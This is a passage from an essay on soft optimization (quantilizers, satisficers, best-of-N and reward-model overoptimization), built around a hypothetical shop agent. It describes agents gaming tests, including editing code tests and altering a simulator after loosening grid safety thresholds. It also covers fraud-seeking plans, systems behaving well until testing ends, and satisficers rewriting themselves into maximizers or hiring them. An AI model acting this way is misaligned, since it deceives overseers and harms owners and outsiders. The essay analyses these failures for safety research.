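A compromise between policing each step and approving a whole month's plan is to restrict the situations the agent brings about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often an agent visits each situation with how often a base policy does, and penalizes the difference while the agent learns. In the shop, this penalty could discourage the agent from filling one customer's inbox with forty reminders, since managers hardly ever produce that situation. In the study's test environments, agents that optimized the proxy without the penalty ended up with less true reward than the base policy, while agents trained with the penalty could end up with more. The method isn't a quantilizer, and it doesn't come with the 1/q guarantee in the form above.

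*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already analysed quantilizing agents in tasks with many steps. It took the agents' threshold as given and left open whether an agent could adjust it as it learns.

A more sceptical argument is that a quantilizer is nothing new. A 2021 post listed in LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* equates it with a maximizer with limited output. A maximizer that can only write plans up to n bits (0s or 1s) long should do about as well as a quantilizer whose q is 1/2ⁿ.

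There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ plans of n bits or fewer, so the best one makes up more than one part in 2ⁿ⁺¹ of the total. A quantilizer that accepts only the top one part in 2ⁿ⁺¹ therefore has to pick that plan or one equally good. Conversely, in a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the quantilizer's base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ will be good enough for the quantilizer to accept. The maximizer can therefore find an acceptable plan numbered around 2ⁿ and specify it by writing "carry out plan number m", which takes about n bits plus a fixed number for the instruction itself.

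By this measure, drawing from the top 1% gives about 7 bits and drawing from the top 0.01% about 13. That allows a decent amount of choice in a single decision but very little when spread over a month of decisions, which fits the calculation with 100 steps. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was dissatisfied with that approach.

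This conclusion seems too strong. The equivalence leaves out a fixed number of extra bits, and 10 extra bits would change q by a factor of about 1,000, more than the whole difference between the two developers' systems. So for moderate values of q, we can't infer much from the argument about how well a quantilizer would do. The argument also compares only how well the two systems achieve a goal, not how safely. If an exploit scored highest, even a maximizer confined to managers' plans would always take it, while a quantilizer usually wouldn't.

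### Small tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in 2019, each with a flawed proxy.

| Game | Proxy | Intended goal | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with copying all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, otherwise about the same |
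| Video Pinball | Game score | High score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The base distribution consisted of recordings of people playing 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the runs by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones, with cutoffs from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared the results with those of an agent that imitated all the runs and an agent that learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

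In all three games, the maximizer scored well on the proxy but badly on the intended goal, and the quantilizers beat it on the intended goal. This is encouraging, but Carey chose proxies that were easy to exploit, so the results don't measure how much worse a quantilizer would do than a maximizer when the proxy is reasonably accurate.

Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. According to the theory, the best results should have come in Video Pinball, the one game in which unrecorded effects could only be harmful.

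A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the recordings amounts to about 38 runs of Hopper, 9 of Mountain Car and 4 of Video Pinball, and four runs are probably too few for a network to learn pinball. Carey warns that the quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the strategy the theory describes.

Later research on learning from recorded behaviour supports this explanation. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tests a very similar method, which ranks recorded runs by their results and imitates only the top 10%, 25% or 40%. Where data was plentiful, this method could match or beat more elaborate ones. On Atari games, where data was relatively scarce, the paper's own method could do better because it learned from the poor runs too. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) reaches a similar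 conclusion by proof. If a method keeps only a tenth of the runs, its guarantee rests on a tenth of the data, and it loses any information about the environment in the discarded runs. Because this loss comes from how the system learns rather than from its restraint, a developer could avoid it by training on every run and applying the fraction q only when the system chooses what to do.

Language models allow this because they can produce many candidate answers on demand. In a common technique called best-of-N, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model called the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is returned. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse a variant that picks at random from the top N/M answers, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They judge each method by its win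 rate, which is how often its answer is truly better than one drawn from the original model, with ties counting half.

The paper proves that best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate if the developer tunes N well, but that it can exploit flaws in the reward model if N is too large. The quantilizing variant also achieves the best possible win rate, so a well-tuned quantilizer gives up no performance on this measure. Its performance also doesn't decay as N grows.

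However, win rates against random answers can understate how much performance a cautious system gives up. With perfect scoring, an answer from the top 1% beats a random answer 99.5% of the time, and an answer from the top 0.01% does so 99.995% of the time. The difference is about half a percentage point even if the scores follow the Pareto distribution and the cautious system gives up 90% of the value, because a win rate measures only how often an answer is better. In a direct contest between the two systems, the more selective one would have the better answer 99.5% of the time, although the customer might barely care if the scores are normally distributed. To measure the performance lost through restraint, a developer would need to know the size of the difference as well as the win rate.

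### Guaranteed and actual losses in search

Researchers have measured the loss much better in cases where holding back saves computation. Some search programs accept any solution within a fixed factor of the best one. That factor limits how much performance they can lose, and researchers have checked how much they actually lose.

The best-known example is a variant of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route to a goal. For each partial route, A* adds the length so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining length, h, and extends the route with the lowest total. If h is never too high, the finished route is optimal. Weighted A* uses g + W × h instead, with W above 1, which makes the program favor routes that seem closer to the goal. The route it finds is at most W times as long as the shortest one. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), weighted A* can often find a nearly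 optimal solution in a small fraction of the time needed to find an optimal one.

In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) compared the guaranteed limit on solution cost with the actual cost on 568 problems from a planning competition. They tested values of W from 1.2 to 16 with six ways of estimating the remaining cost. With five of the six estimates, the median solution was optimal at every value of W, even when the guarantee allowed 16 times the optimal cost. Three quarters of the solutions cost less than 1.15 times the optimum. With the sixth estimate, the median rose to at most 1.1 times the optimum.

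The sample favours easier problems because it includes only problems that every version of the program could solve within 30 minutes. In three other domains, including a sliding-tile puzzle and a vehicle-routing problem, the median solution was no longer optimal once W reached 2, though the worst solutions were not as bad as those for the competition problems.

Part of the gap comes from the way the guarantee is proved. The standard derivation multiplies the cost of the route so far by W, although the program inflates only its estimate of the remaining cost. Holte and colleagues found no reason for this step except that it simplifies the algebra. They derived a tighter bound that the program can calculate after it finishes. In one of their examples, W is 10, the best route costs 20 and the program finds one that costs 22. The original guarantee allows a cost of up to 200, but the later calculation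 shows that the route is within about 21% of the optimum. A similar calculation might help the vendor of a restrained system, since customers are more likely to accept a restraint if the vendor can show how little performance was lost on each job.

*Optimal and Bounded Suboptimal Any-Angle Multi-agent Pathfinding* (2024) found a comparable gap when planning routes for several agents that must not collide. The best-performing version of its program guaranteed plans no more than 25% worse than optimal, and the plans it produced were no more than 2% worse on average.

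Not every restrained optimizer will lose as little performance as weighted A*. Weighted A* does well partly because it still searches for a short route and drops only the requirement to prove that no shorter one exists. A quantilizer picks at random from the range of options it allows, so its average result is the average of that range. The route planner's objective is also correct, so using up the rest of its allowance for longer routes would not protect against anything.

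A related method, focal search, comes closer to restraint for safety. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) explains that the method lists partial solutions whose estimated total cost is within a factor w of the lowest estimate, then can choose among them by another criterion. That criterion is usually how quickly the program can reach a solution. A planner for the shop could instead choose the least drastic plan among those predicted to bring in at least 90% of the best plan's sales. It might then give up close to the full 10%, because it would no longer be trying to sell more.

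A relative cutoff like this has a commercial advantage over a fixed sales target. If a better model finds an honest plan that raises sales by 60%, the cutoff rises too, and the owner's loss stays at 10% or less. But a dishonest plan also raises the cutoff. If invoicing strangers would bring in $100,000 and the best honest plan $58,000, every honest plan falls below the $90,000 cutoff, and the planner chooses the least drastic of the fraudulent plans above it.

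## When optimizing less produces better results

A system that scores 200 where its rival scores 20 is better only if the scores accurately measure how well each system does its job. If they come from a flawed proxy, the higher-scoring system may do its job worse, and then its developer has no commercial reason to optimize so hard.

This is easiest to see in best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, because N controls how hard the system optimizes. In the earlier example of a sound plan, a mediocre plan and a rare exploit that the proxy slightly overrates, suppose the shop's agent draws N plans from the base distribution and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. It carries out the mediocre plan only if all N plans are mediocre, which has probability 0.49^N. It carries out the exploit if at least one is the exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N.

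| Plans drawn (N) | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few draws help because they usually include a sound plan. With four draws, the chance that every plan is mediocre is about 6%, so further draws mainly raise the chance of drawing the exploit. With 19 or more draws, the agent does worse than if it had carried out its first plan. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

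### A curve with a peak

Measuring overoptimization in real language models would normally require a great many human ratings. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality.

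They measured the amount of optimization by its KL divergence, which describes how far the optimized system has moved from the starting model. For each answer the optimized system gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, then average over all its answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in true reward over the starting model follows the curve

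R = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how fast optimization helps at first and β how strongly the proxy's flaws drag the result down later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on batches of up to 60,000, where it still held.

They attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may reward length itself, and a system that optimizes hard enough for that reward will produce rambling answers.

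Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 family, which could not deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that the curve might not hold for systems that could. That warning matters more now that agents have reportedly modified the tests that check their code, according to recent reports cited by Marklund and colleagues.

### Why stopping short costs so little

The curve reaches its peak at d* = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β). At a fraction x of that distance, the improvement as a share of the maximum is

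2x − x² = 1 − (1 − x)².

A system that goes 80% of the way to the peak keeps 96% of the improvement, and one that goes halfway keeps 75%. The loss is small near the peak because the curve is almost flat there.

| Answers drawn (N) | Share of the best distance d* | Share of the maximum improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 49% | 74% |
| 100 | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 118% | 97% |
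| 60,000 | 130% | 91% |

A developer who draws 100 answers instead of 1,000 loses 5% of the improvement but uses 90% less computing. Drawing 10,000 would lose 3% and use ten times as much computing as drawing 1,000. Developers rarely know exactly how many answers would give the best result, so the difference in computing alone should make them lean toward stopping early.

Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, produced a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d). The same calculation gives x(1 − ln x) as the share of the maximum, so going 80% of the way to the peak achieves 98% of the maximum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. It is unclear from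 the data which shape is right, but both are flat near the top.

Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which subtracts points from the system's score as it moves away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training sooner. It did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that other training settings might change the result.

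### Best-of-N against a more cautious method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the peak is a general problem for best-of-N. It shows that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison system by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate. The loss can grow because a reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few rare answers, and a large batch is likely to contain some of those.

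Even with a well-chosen N, the loss in the worst cases is on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method would reduce it to the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, also scores a batch of answers but doesn't automatically return the top one. It calculates a cutoff, rejects every answer below it, and picks from the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is and limits the factor by which any answer's probability can increase. Its performance guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as N grows.

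They tested both methods with batches of 8,192 answers and four reward models. The results below are for the language model Mistral-7B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and MATH (harder). Each figure is the percentage change in the number of correct answers compared with picking one answer at random.

| Reward model, smallest to largest | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
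|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection, and the cautious method got about 18% more GSM8K problems right than best-of-N. With the largest, the cautious method got about 6% fewer right. Whether caution helped depended on the quality of the reward model. On tests of college mathematics and chemistry, the differences were too small to mean much given the margins of error.

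The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution setting but left N at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform about equally when N is tuned as well. They suspect this is because answers on these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case.

Sriraman and Block's 2026 analysis found that a well-tuned best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate. They attribute the disagreement to what each paper measures. Huang and colleagues count the size of a mistake, so one terrible answer can outweigh many slightly better ones, while a win rate counts only how often one answer beats another. The pessimistic method can have a much lower win rate than drawing at random from the top fraction of answers.

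In the three-plan example, that simpler method, the quantilizer described earlier, gave an average true acceptability of 0.88 when drawing from the top half, while best-of-N never gets above 0.84. Yet Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever developers don't need performance to hold up as N grows. This is a bad sign for the quantilizer's commercial prospects, but less so for restraint in general, because a developer who tunes N is also deciding how much to optimize.

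### When a limit on distance fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that limiting KL divergence can completely fail to prevent overoptimization if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose errors in the shop's proxy give a plan a 1/t² chance of scoring above any large number t. The agent behaves normally 99.99% of the time and picks a plan that scores above a million the other 0.01%. This raises its average score by about 100 or more, but its KL divergence is less than 0.002, about 1% of what choosing the better of two answers would produce. Scores that high come almost entirely from error, so the owner gains essentially nothing. By picking even rarer plans even less often, the agent could raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence shrank toward zero.

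The KL divergence barely increases because it averages logarithms. Plans scoring above a million have become 100 million times more likely, but the natural logarithm of 100 million is only about 18, and the agent picks such a plan only once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% can make a plan at most 100 times more likely.

Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that accepts anything scoring above a threshold, which they say could represent a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable actions. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold far enough returns average true value to what it was with no threshold, because the extra selection only finds larger errors.

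When errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, however, true value keeps rising as the threshold rises. There is no peak, so any restraint gives up some performance. This case most strongly supports the objection that holding back makes AI systems less competitive.

It's unclear which case today's proxies resemble. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would have exceeded 13 units and the average score would hardly have risen. Gao and colleagues still found a peak. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors aren't independent of quality, since whatever inflates a reward model's score may also make the answer worse.

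A developer can rule out the extreme failure by capping the score. The cap is harmless if huge scores are always mistakes, but it can distort the goal. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Better reward models move the peak

Developers can also improve the proxy so that it takes more optimization to reach the peak. Gao and colleagues found that β falls as reward models get larger. Halving β while α stays the same would double both the best distance and the maximum improvement.

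More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They conclude that developers should let the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm itself.

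Aouad and colleagues give a fairly simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't do better than identify the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of n answers is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly. The formula fitted well across three sizes of reward model, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest model, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They have yet to test the formula on human preferences.

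If the improvement is exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by about 40% and doubles the KL divergence worth allowing. A vendor who adopted the better reward model but kept the old limit would stop at about 71% of the new best distance, where distance is the square root of KL divergence. On Gao and colleagues' curve, it would still get 92% of the available improvement. This sort of limit stays useful much longer than a fixed sales target, at least when only the amount of data increases.

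Fresh feedback could move the peak further out. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new reward model at several points during reinforcement learning. If the curve's coefficients stay the same each time and the distances add up, k rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and the maximum improvement by k. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

### Goldilocks' law

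Marklund and colleagues use "Goldilocks' law" for the broader claim that having an agent with an imperfect goal and suitably limited capabilities can be better than having no agent.

Their energy-grid example shows the two extremes. If the coding agent does nothing, the utility keeps the service it already has. An extremely capable agent whose goal is to reduce the number of outages while passing simulation tests may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent between these extremes might simply fix some bugs.

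The theorem is narrower than this picture suggests. It starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of these starting policies may turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, however little information the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy at some level of pressure beats the starting policies on average.

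The theorem doesn't show how to find that proxy or that level, or how large the gain will be. Its penalty is also infinite for any policy outside the starting set, so the agent chooses only among policies that already looked best. The theorem proves that limited optimization can be useful, but it gives little evidence about whether a limited agent could compete with one free to invent something new.

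Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. They call for methods that reduce the risk without losing that value, and suggest that agents keep learning what people want while working, instead of pursuing a fixed goal.

### The profitable stopping point and the safe one

Overoptimization doesn't refute the objection from competition, because every competitor gains by stopping where quality peaks. If drawing 1,000 answers gives the best product, a profit-seeking firm will draw about 1,000, whether or not it cares about safety. A firm that draws 60,000 pays more for worse answers. So the evidence shows that some restraint doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage, and competition should encourage that much by itself, provided buyers judge real results rather than, say, benchmark scores that a system can raise by cheating.

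The contested cost arises when safety requires a firm to stop optimizing before its profit peaks. Suppose profit follows Gao and colleagues' curve, d(α − βd), where d is the distance optimized, but optimization also does γd² of harm to people who aren't the firm's customers. Profit is highest at d = α/(2β). If the harm to outsiders is counted, the best stopping point is d = α/(2(β + γ)), which is β/(β + γ) of the profit-maximizing distance.

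| Harm to outsiders (γ) | Safe stopping point, as a share of the profitable one | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|
| β/4 | 80% | 4% |
| β | 50% | 25% |
| 4β | 20% | 64% |

The form of the harm is an assumption, but the pattern should hold wherever profit has a smooth peak. A small gap between the two stopping points costs very little, but the cost rises quickly as the gap widens.

Better reward models could widen the gap. Suppose γ is a quarter of β, and the developer then improves its measure of what customers want enough to cut β by three quarters. If the new measure still excludes harm to outsiders, γ stays the same and now equals β, and the cost of safe restraint rises from 4% of profit to 25%. The restrained firm would earn about three times as much as before but be further behind its unrestrained rival. A measure that included harm to outsiders would narrow the gap, but customers may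 not pay for that part.

A developer looking for the most profitable N could easily miss a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 answers, because it may hardly affect average quality. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was in the starting model. With the peak at 1,000 answers, a developer who wants to reduce this limit tenfold must draw only 100 and gives up 5% of the improvement. Reducing it a hundredfold means drawing 10 and giving up 26%, and reducing it a thousandfold means drawing one, which is no optimization at all. Many firms could probably accept a 5% loss for the sake of caution, but customers would be much more likely to notice a loss of 26%.

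## Setting the threshold and keeping it in place

Stopping a little short of the most profitable point may cost a firm only a few percent if somebody sets the threshold well, but that takes more information than most owners have. Even a good threshold does little if the owner later loosens it or the agent finds a way around it.

### What the owner has to know

Suppose the shop's agent can think of 1,000 plans. Five are dishonest, and each would raise recorded sales by 30%. Of the honest plans, 500 would raise sales by less than 2%, 400 by between 2% and 8% (4% on average), 80 by between 8% and 11% (9% on average) and 15 by between 11% and 12% (11.5% on average). The agent picks at random among the plans that reach the owner's target.

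| Sales target | Honest plans that qualify | Chance of a dishonest plan | Average rise from honest plans | Average rise in recorded sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 495 | 1% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 95 | 5% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 11% | 15 | 25% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 13% | 0 | 100% | none | 30% |

A target of 2% is too low, because the honest plans that meet it raise sales by only 5% on average, while the best would raise them by 12%. A target of 8% closes much of that gap. Raising the target from 8% to 11% adds about 2 percentage points to the gain from honest plans but makes fraud five times as likely. Only fraudulent plans can meet a target of 13%.

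So 8% looks sensible, and restraint at that level gives up fairly little. But to know this, the owner would need to know that honest plans can reach 12%, that only dishonest ones go higher, and that the last few points below 12% are worth little. A real shop's books contain almost none of this information. What honest plans can achieve also changes over time. They might easily reach a target in December and fall short of the same target in January, when the agent could meet it only by cheating.

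Developers of language models have better tools for estimating what is achievable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a method for predicting the largest gain in reward available at a given KL divergence from samples of the original model's output alone. If the reward is a flawed proxy, some of the predicted gain may come from exploiting its flaws. The paper also shows that the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the ideal reward grows exponentially with the inverse of the KL penalty, so a developer who has already made the penalty small should be especially wary of reducing it further.

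Whether selecting among plans is worth any risk depends on how steeply value rises near the top. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that if ordinary plans all score about equally well, an agent should copy them, because being selective increases the possible hidden harm and gains almost nothing. A quantilizer makes sense when some plans are much better than average and still fairly common.

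The harm that the proxy leaves out is the hardest thing to estimate. Demski and Garrabrant describe setting a quantilizer by estimating the average error c on ordinary plans, choosing an acceptable level of risk r, and drawing from the top fraction c/r of plans. With the earlier figures of $5 for c and $500 for r, that fraction is 1%. They ask how anyone would estimate c or choose r, and leave both questions open.

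A wrong estimate of c can be expensive. The next table shows the quantilizer's average gain in recorded sales over an ordinary plan, minus the most unrecorded damage it could do on average. It assumes, as before, that sales from managers' plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2,000.

| Agent draws from | Gain in recorded sales | Guaranteed gain if c is $5 | Guaranteed gain if c is $50 |
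|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | $3,510 | $3,460 | $3,010 |
| Top 1% | $5,330 | $4,830 | $330 |
| Top 0.1% | $6,730 | $1,730 | −$43,270 |

An owner who believes the damage is $5 would choose the top 1%. If the damage is really $50, the guarantee almost disappears, and the top 10% would have been a much better choice. The recorded sales are the same in both cases, so the owner can't detect the mistake from them.

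Some researchers propose calculating the threshold instead of guessing it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for finding how hard a system can optimize an imperfect reward before the results get worse. This should help a developer find the most profitable stopping point, but harm to outsiders may begin well before that. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) proposes choosing a quantilizer's q from a statistical bound on the proxy's reliability. The agent would then optimize harder only when it had evidence that its proxy was more reliable.

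### A method that uses thresholds

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports one of the few practical tests of satisficing in language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while others, such as harmlessness, only have to reach a set level.

SITAlign works while the model writes, so it needs no retraining. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and samples possible continuations to estimate how the finished answer would score on each objective. It then makes the tokens that lead to better scores more likely, while keeping the model close to its usual behaviour. It gives harmlessness only about as much weight as is needed to reach the harmlessness threshold, and none if the answer would clear the threshold anyway.

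To find a threshold, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each test prompt. A reward model scored the answers' harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which ones were harmless. More than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher passed GPT-4's check, so the researchers saw little reason to aim for higher scores. They describe choosing a threshold as "not particularly challenging" in practice.

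They tested SITAlign on three tasks, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model.

| Prompts | Objective to maximize | Objective with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humor |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source |

GPT-4 compared each answer with one from the unmodified model, and the researchers counted how often the new answer won or tied. They set the threshold at a 50% win-or-tie rate on the secondary objective. The main competitor was MOD, which maximizes a weighted combination of both objectives. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's on the first task and about 10% higher on the second. SITAlign also beat MOD on summary quality and outperformed simpler methods that optimize a single reward.

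However, MOD did better on the secondary objectives. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because MOD would probably have been more helpful too if it had put less weight on harmlessness. SITAlign also weights the objectives, but it calculates the weights from the threshold. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from not giving up helpfulness for more harmlessness than the researchers required. When they raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

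*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) extends the use of a safety threshold to models that reason before answering, and again finds that above the threshold, the share of safe responses levels off at about 90%. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small calibration set to calculate how heavily to penalize unsafe answers. Developers then don't have to tune the penalty by hand, but somebody still has to decide how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable.

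That decision is relatively easy for harmlessness because GPT-4 can judge an answer immediately. The shop's owner has no comparable way to judge a plan whose damage may appear months later. Stopping at a score that leaves up to a tenth of answers harmful may also be unwise if some of them are very harmful.

SITAlign still maximizes its main objective, which is the part of the system this debate is mostly about restraining. In the shop, a similar agent would push sales as high as possible while keeping expected customer complaints below a limit. Invoicing strangers might not breach that limit, since strangers aren't customers and their complaints may never be counted. The limit also applies to an expected value, so many good outcomes can offset a few terrible ones. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

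### Why thresholds loosen

In the table of sales targets, recorded sales improve each time the owner raises the target, from 5.3% up to 30%. An owner who judges the agent by recorded sales therefore has a reason to keep raising the target, even though the last increase makes fraud certain.

The owner may get little warning from experience. Suppose the agent chooses a new plan each month and the owner raises the target from 2% to 8%. The chance of a year without fraud is still 54%, and after such a year the owner might reasonably conclude that the change was safe. At 11%, the chance of three months without fraud is 42%.

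Loosening the threshold is risky because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, then behave very differently once strong optimization reaches unfamiliar options. Deliberate manipulation is even harder to detect in advance, because a manipulative system has a reason to behave well until testing is over. An owner who loosens the threshold a little at a time and checks the results could therefore still miss a problem until it occurs.

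Commercial pressure will probably lead vendors to loosen the threshold before they abandon the restrained design. Replacing a restrained optimizer with a maximizer may require new engineering, and customers or regulators might notice. A vendor who only loosens the threshold can still advertise the product as restrained. The objection that competition will drive restrained systems off the market may therefore be wrong, but its main concern may still be justified, because the systems that remain could have thresholds too loose to restrain much.

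A commenter on Gillen's proposal objected that there will always be a temptation to let the agent optimize slightly more, and that people may learn they have gone too far only afterwards. The reply was that a setting derived from theory should be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. This seems right, since a vendor who wanted a looser setting would have to claim that the proxy had become more reliable, and an outsider could ask for the evidence. But the vendor would probably also be the one measuring that reliability.

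### Satisficers that become maximizers

An agent may also remove its own threshold without its owner's help. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to modify itself could easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if the satisficer could reach the target by some complicated strategy, a maximizer could carry out that strategy or a better one. The satisficer may therefore rewrite itself if that is easier than working out the strategy.

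A commenter gave an example in which this is the only acceptable choice. A game-show contestant gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can accept 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer with a target of 9, she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to 9. She therefore has to become a maximizer before the toss to reach her target.

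Another reader replied that she could plan in advance to refuse the 9 without changing herself. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer of this kind would already behave like a maximizer. In the example it would, because only one strategy reaches the target. But if the target were 8, both strategies would reach it, and another commenter noted that the agent could then use its original rule to choose between them. The pressure to maximize is greatest when the target is close to the best achievable result, which is another reason not to set it too high.

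Despite its title, Armstrong's post shows only that satisficers have no objection to becoming maximizers, not that they generally prefer to. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimization makes this distinction by calling satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also of others. How often it would switch depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. An agent that takes the first or easiest one might switch often, since handing over the job is usually easier than doing it.

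Forbidding the agent to edit its own code wouldn't solve the problem, because it could build or hire a maximizer instead. The shop's agent might give a pricing service full control of the shop's prices and tell it to maximize revenue. Once sales had risen by 10%, the agent would have met its target, but the pricing service would keep trying to increase revenue.

Quantilizers resist this somewhat better. According to GreaterWrong, a quantilizer is less likely to rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer. Few human managers would do either, and a quantilizer can make a rare plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is among those managers. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

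Its protection therefore depends on what the base distribution contains. Suppose 2% of managers' plans hand the shop's prices to a revenue-maximizing service, and these plans have the highest predicted sales. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will choose one of them every time. As more businesses adopt maximizing software, more of the managers' plans a quantilizer learns from will use it, so competition could weaken the restraint even if nobody changes q.

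One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested rewarding the agent only if the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11. The agent would then have a reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would make too many.

### Agents that aim for a range

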